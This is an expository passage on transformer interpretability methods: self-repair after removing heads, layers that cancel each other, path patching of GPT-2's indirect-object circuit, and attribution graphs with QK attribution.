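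Two mechanisms contribute to the 70%. Some later attention layers increase their own contribution, as a backup would. Late MLPs also normally lower the leading token's logit, and they lower it less when an earlier layer has raised it less. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to that logit and a later MLP subtracts 1.2 in response. If we remove the attention layer and the MLP then subtracts nothing, the logit falls by only 0.8. The drop is smaller than 2 because the MLP no longer cancels part of the attention layer's effect, not because another layer has taken over its job.

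In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair when individual attention heads were removed, in several model families and on ordinary text. The self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with a clear direct effect, the damage from removing them was hardly related to that effect.

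Even heads in the last layer of Pythia models showed self-repair, although these models run the MLP in parallel with attention, so no head or MLP comes after them. The final normalization was responsible. It divides the stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so normalization divides by a smaller number S′ and enlarges everything that remains:

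change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair. Normalization's share also depends on how researchers remove the head. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, setting its output to zero always made the remaining logits larger, while replacing it with the head's output from other text did so for about 91% of tokens.

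Nobody has established why models develop self-repair. One early suggestion was dropout during training, but the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it. Iterative refinement is another possible explanation, since it predicts this kind of compensation. In either case, a small effect from removing a component shows that the rest of the model can work without it, but the component may still have done a lot when it was present.

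### Layers that undo each other

Later layers also counteract earlier ones in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The pattern was clearest in the first two-thirds of the layers and rarely extended beyond immediate neighbours. It was absent from GPT-2 and the Phi models.

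The researchers also changed how much of a layer's write the next layer received. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the next layer write in the missing direction, much like self-repair, and this was clearest in early layers. Among the 50 strongest directions in a layer's write, the next layer tended to cancel changes completely in some directions and strengthen them by about half in others. But these 50 directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the write's variance, so what happens to the rest is less clear.

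Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the end of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would remove the wrong ones. They did not test this idea directly. If it is right, the next layer may remove a feature that was in the stream after the previous one, and neither layer alone produces the result. The pair of layers would be a better unit to study.

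### Following paths through the indirect-object circuit

Path patching avoids some of these problems by changing what one component passes to another without changing its effects on the rest of the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced it to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the difference averaged 3.56.

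To test a path from one head to another, the researchers ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then reran the original sentence, giving the receiving head the input it would have had if the sending head's output had come from the altered version. The other heads in between kept their original outputs, and everything after the receiving head ran as usual. A sharp drop in the model's preference for "Mary" meant that the path mattered.

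They began at the output and worked backwards:

1. Which heads affect the logits directly? Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) had the largest positive effect. These name mover heads attend mainly to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy what they attend to. Two other heads do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to.
2. Which heads affect the queries of the name movers? Four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John". Their writes make the name movers attend less to "John", which leaves "Mary".
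3. Which heads affect the values of these four heads? Two attend from the second "John" to the first. Two others are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John". Both pairs pass on mainly the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself.
4. Which heads affect the keys of the induction heads? Previous-token heads record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it.

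The circuit uses all three kinds of composition, through queries in the second step, values in the third and keys in the fourth. In the expansion with frozen attention patterns, information about "Mary" reaches the output through a single attention head, the name mover. But the path that determines where the name mover attends can run through three earlier heads in sequence.

The complete circuit has 26 heads. When all other heads were replaced by their average output, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence with a second "Mary" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding another "John" lowered it to 0.4%.

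The circuit is still incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Even then, a search for the largest mismatch found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 logits. A smaller circuit without the backups came within 0.1 logits of the full model's normal score, so a circuit can match the model's behaviour without containing everything the model uses. The MLPs also remain unexplained. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing all of them at once left the model unable to do the task.

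### Every path, or only the links?

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete paths from input to output. A network of two blocks computes x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)). They give each occurrence of the input its own name:

a + f₁(b) + f₂(c + f₁(d))

If all four letters stand for x, the expression is the original network. To test the path through both blocks, we replace only d with a different input. Because f₂ still receives the sum c + f₁(d), the method works for nonlinear blocks. It measures the effect of replacing a path's input, but doesn't split the second block's response into a separate output for each path.

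A less detailed approach is to study the links between components instead of whole paths. Each component reads the sum of all earlier writes, so we can change one write for a single reader without changing it for the others. A network with n blocks has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 links, including those from the input and to the output. The 54-block image network has 1,540 links, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths.

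Changing a link and changing a path can have different effects once there are three blocks. Suppose block 1 affects block 2, which affects both block 3 and the output. If we change the link from block 1 to block 2, we change what block 2 sends to both block 3 and the output. To change only the path through blocks 1, 2 and 3, we need separate copies of block 2 for block 3 and the output. Links are enough to find which components exchange information, but a claim about a particular chain of steps requires paths.

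Testing complete paths can expose gaps in a simple explanation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer model without MLPs. On their scale, 0% means the account does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% means it matches the original model's loss on every token. The simplest version scored 28.2%. Adding paths from several recent tokens and paths through first-layer heads that attend to the current token raised the score to 55.2%. One head also repeats earlier words that are generally likely to recur, and including paths for this behaviour raised the score to 73.5%.

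A high score shows that a set of paths is sufficient, but not that it is complete. If nine identical components decide an answer by majority vote, any five of them reproduce it perfectly, and adding the other four does not raise the score. A network that works as an ensemble could therefore appear to have a small, well-defined circuit.

The choice of replacement also matters. In prompts where GPT-2 small has to continue a range of numbers, adding noise to the input of head 6.1 lowered the chance of a number coming next from 88.1% to 83.9%. When the head instead received its input from a prompt with a different number, the chance was 88.3%. The head may help the model recognize that a number is present without carrying information about which number it is. Causal tracing uses noise, so it can pick up both kinds of information.

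Testing every link separately is slow in a large model. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a faster method, edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all links from gradients with two forward passes and one backward pass. Because gradients describe the effect of small changes, the method can miss a link whose effect appears only after a large change, as the Jacobian missed the first block's effect in the two-block example.

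### Attribution graphs and the missing attention

Heads and MLPs often do several jobs at once, so researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs in 2025 to trace smaller units. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders, whose units, called features, are each meant to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a first name. Each feature active on a given prompt becomes a node in the graph, and a link between two nodes shows how much the earlier one influences the later one.

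To make these influences add up, the method freezes the attention patterns, as in the path expansion of attention-only models. The graph therefore doesn't explain why a head attended to a particular token. It also sums the contributions of all heads and chains of heads between two features. In an example from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about "Aunt Sally" and later completes another "Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph mainly links the first "Sally" to the answer and doesn't show how the model found the right word to copy.

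Their extension, called QK attribution, splits the attention score instead. If the state at the current token is a sum of features uᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the state at an earlier token is a sum of features vⱼ with strengths bⱼ, then

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ + terms for biases and unexplained parts

Each term shows how much one pair of features contributed to the score. When the model had to continue a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", two kinds of pairs contributed most. One kind matched "Mary" at the current token with "comes after Mary" at the earlier one, and the other matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle with each other. Mixed pairs contributed little, so the head seems to have combined two separate clues.

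The extension also calculates how much each head contributes to a link. This is difficult when features are several layers apart, because the number of chains of heads between them grows exponentially with distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the state after every layer into features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe a state using only a few active features. In effect, they return from long paths to links between neighbouring layers, but influences through MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

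Experiments supported several of the resulting explanations. When the model answers whether bananas are yellow, some heads respond to a match between the fruit and the colour, and others to a mismatch. Changing features from "yellow" to "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to switch the answer from "Yes" to "No". In the Aunt Sally example, the researchers had to change the input to about 3–10% of all heads to alter the answer. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate for the changed ones, which is called self-repair.

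QK attribution explains attention scores, but not the whole attention pattern. A token can lose attention because another token's score rises, and the method doesn't yet detect this automatically. The graphs also miss some steps because the features don't capture every part of the state. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the model attended to an option with a "correct answer" feature, but the graph could not fully explain how this feature arose. Using these graphs on edited models is also limited, because the transcoders approximate the original model. *Circuit-Diff* found that a fixed transcoder became much less accurate as the number of edits grew, so it changed only one fact in each model.

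### Ordered stages with flexible layers

The evidence for specialized components is strong in some cases. In GPT-2 small, the name that a name mover head attended to was among that head's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The heads that detect repeated names attended the same way in random token sequences, so their behaviour isn't limited to sentences about Mary and John. The steps also occur in a definite order, because a name mover can't use information that a later head writes.

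There is also a strong case against locating a computation in a single layer. Facts can be edited at many depths, backup heads can take over from the heads that normally do a task, and running the middle layers of Llama 2 7B in reverse order hurt performance less than skipping them. Even a specialized head may have several roles. Induction heads are best known for copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, but in the indirect-object circuit they provide the position of a repeated name.

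These findings are compatible if the order of layers matters mainly between stages and can vary somewhat within each stage. In GPT-2 small, the heads that suppress "John" are in layers 7 and 8, and the main name movers are in layers 9 and 10. Swapping layers 7 and 8 would leave all the suppressing heads before the name movers. Swapping layers 8 and 9 would put two name movers before two of the heads they depend on. If the description of the circuit is right, the second swap should reduce performance on this task more, unless backup heads or the MLPs in these layers compensate.
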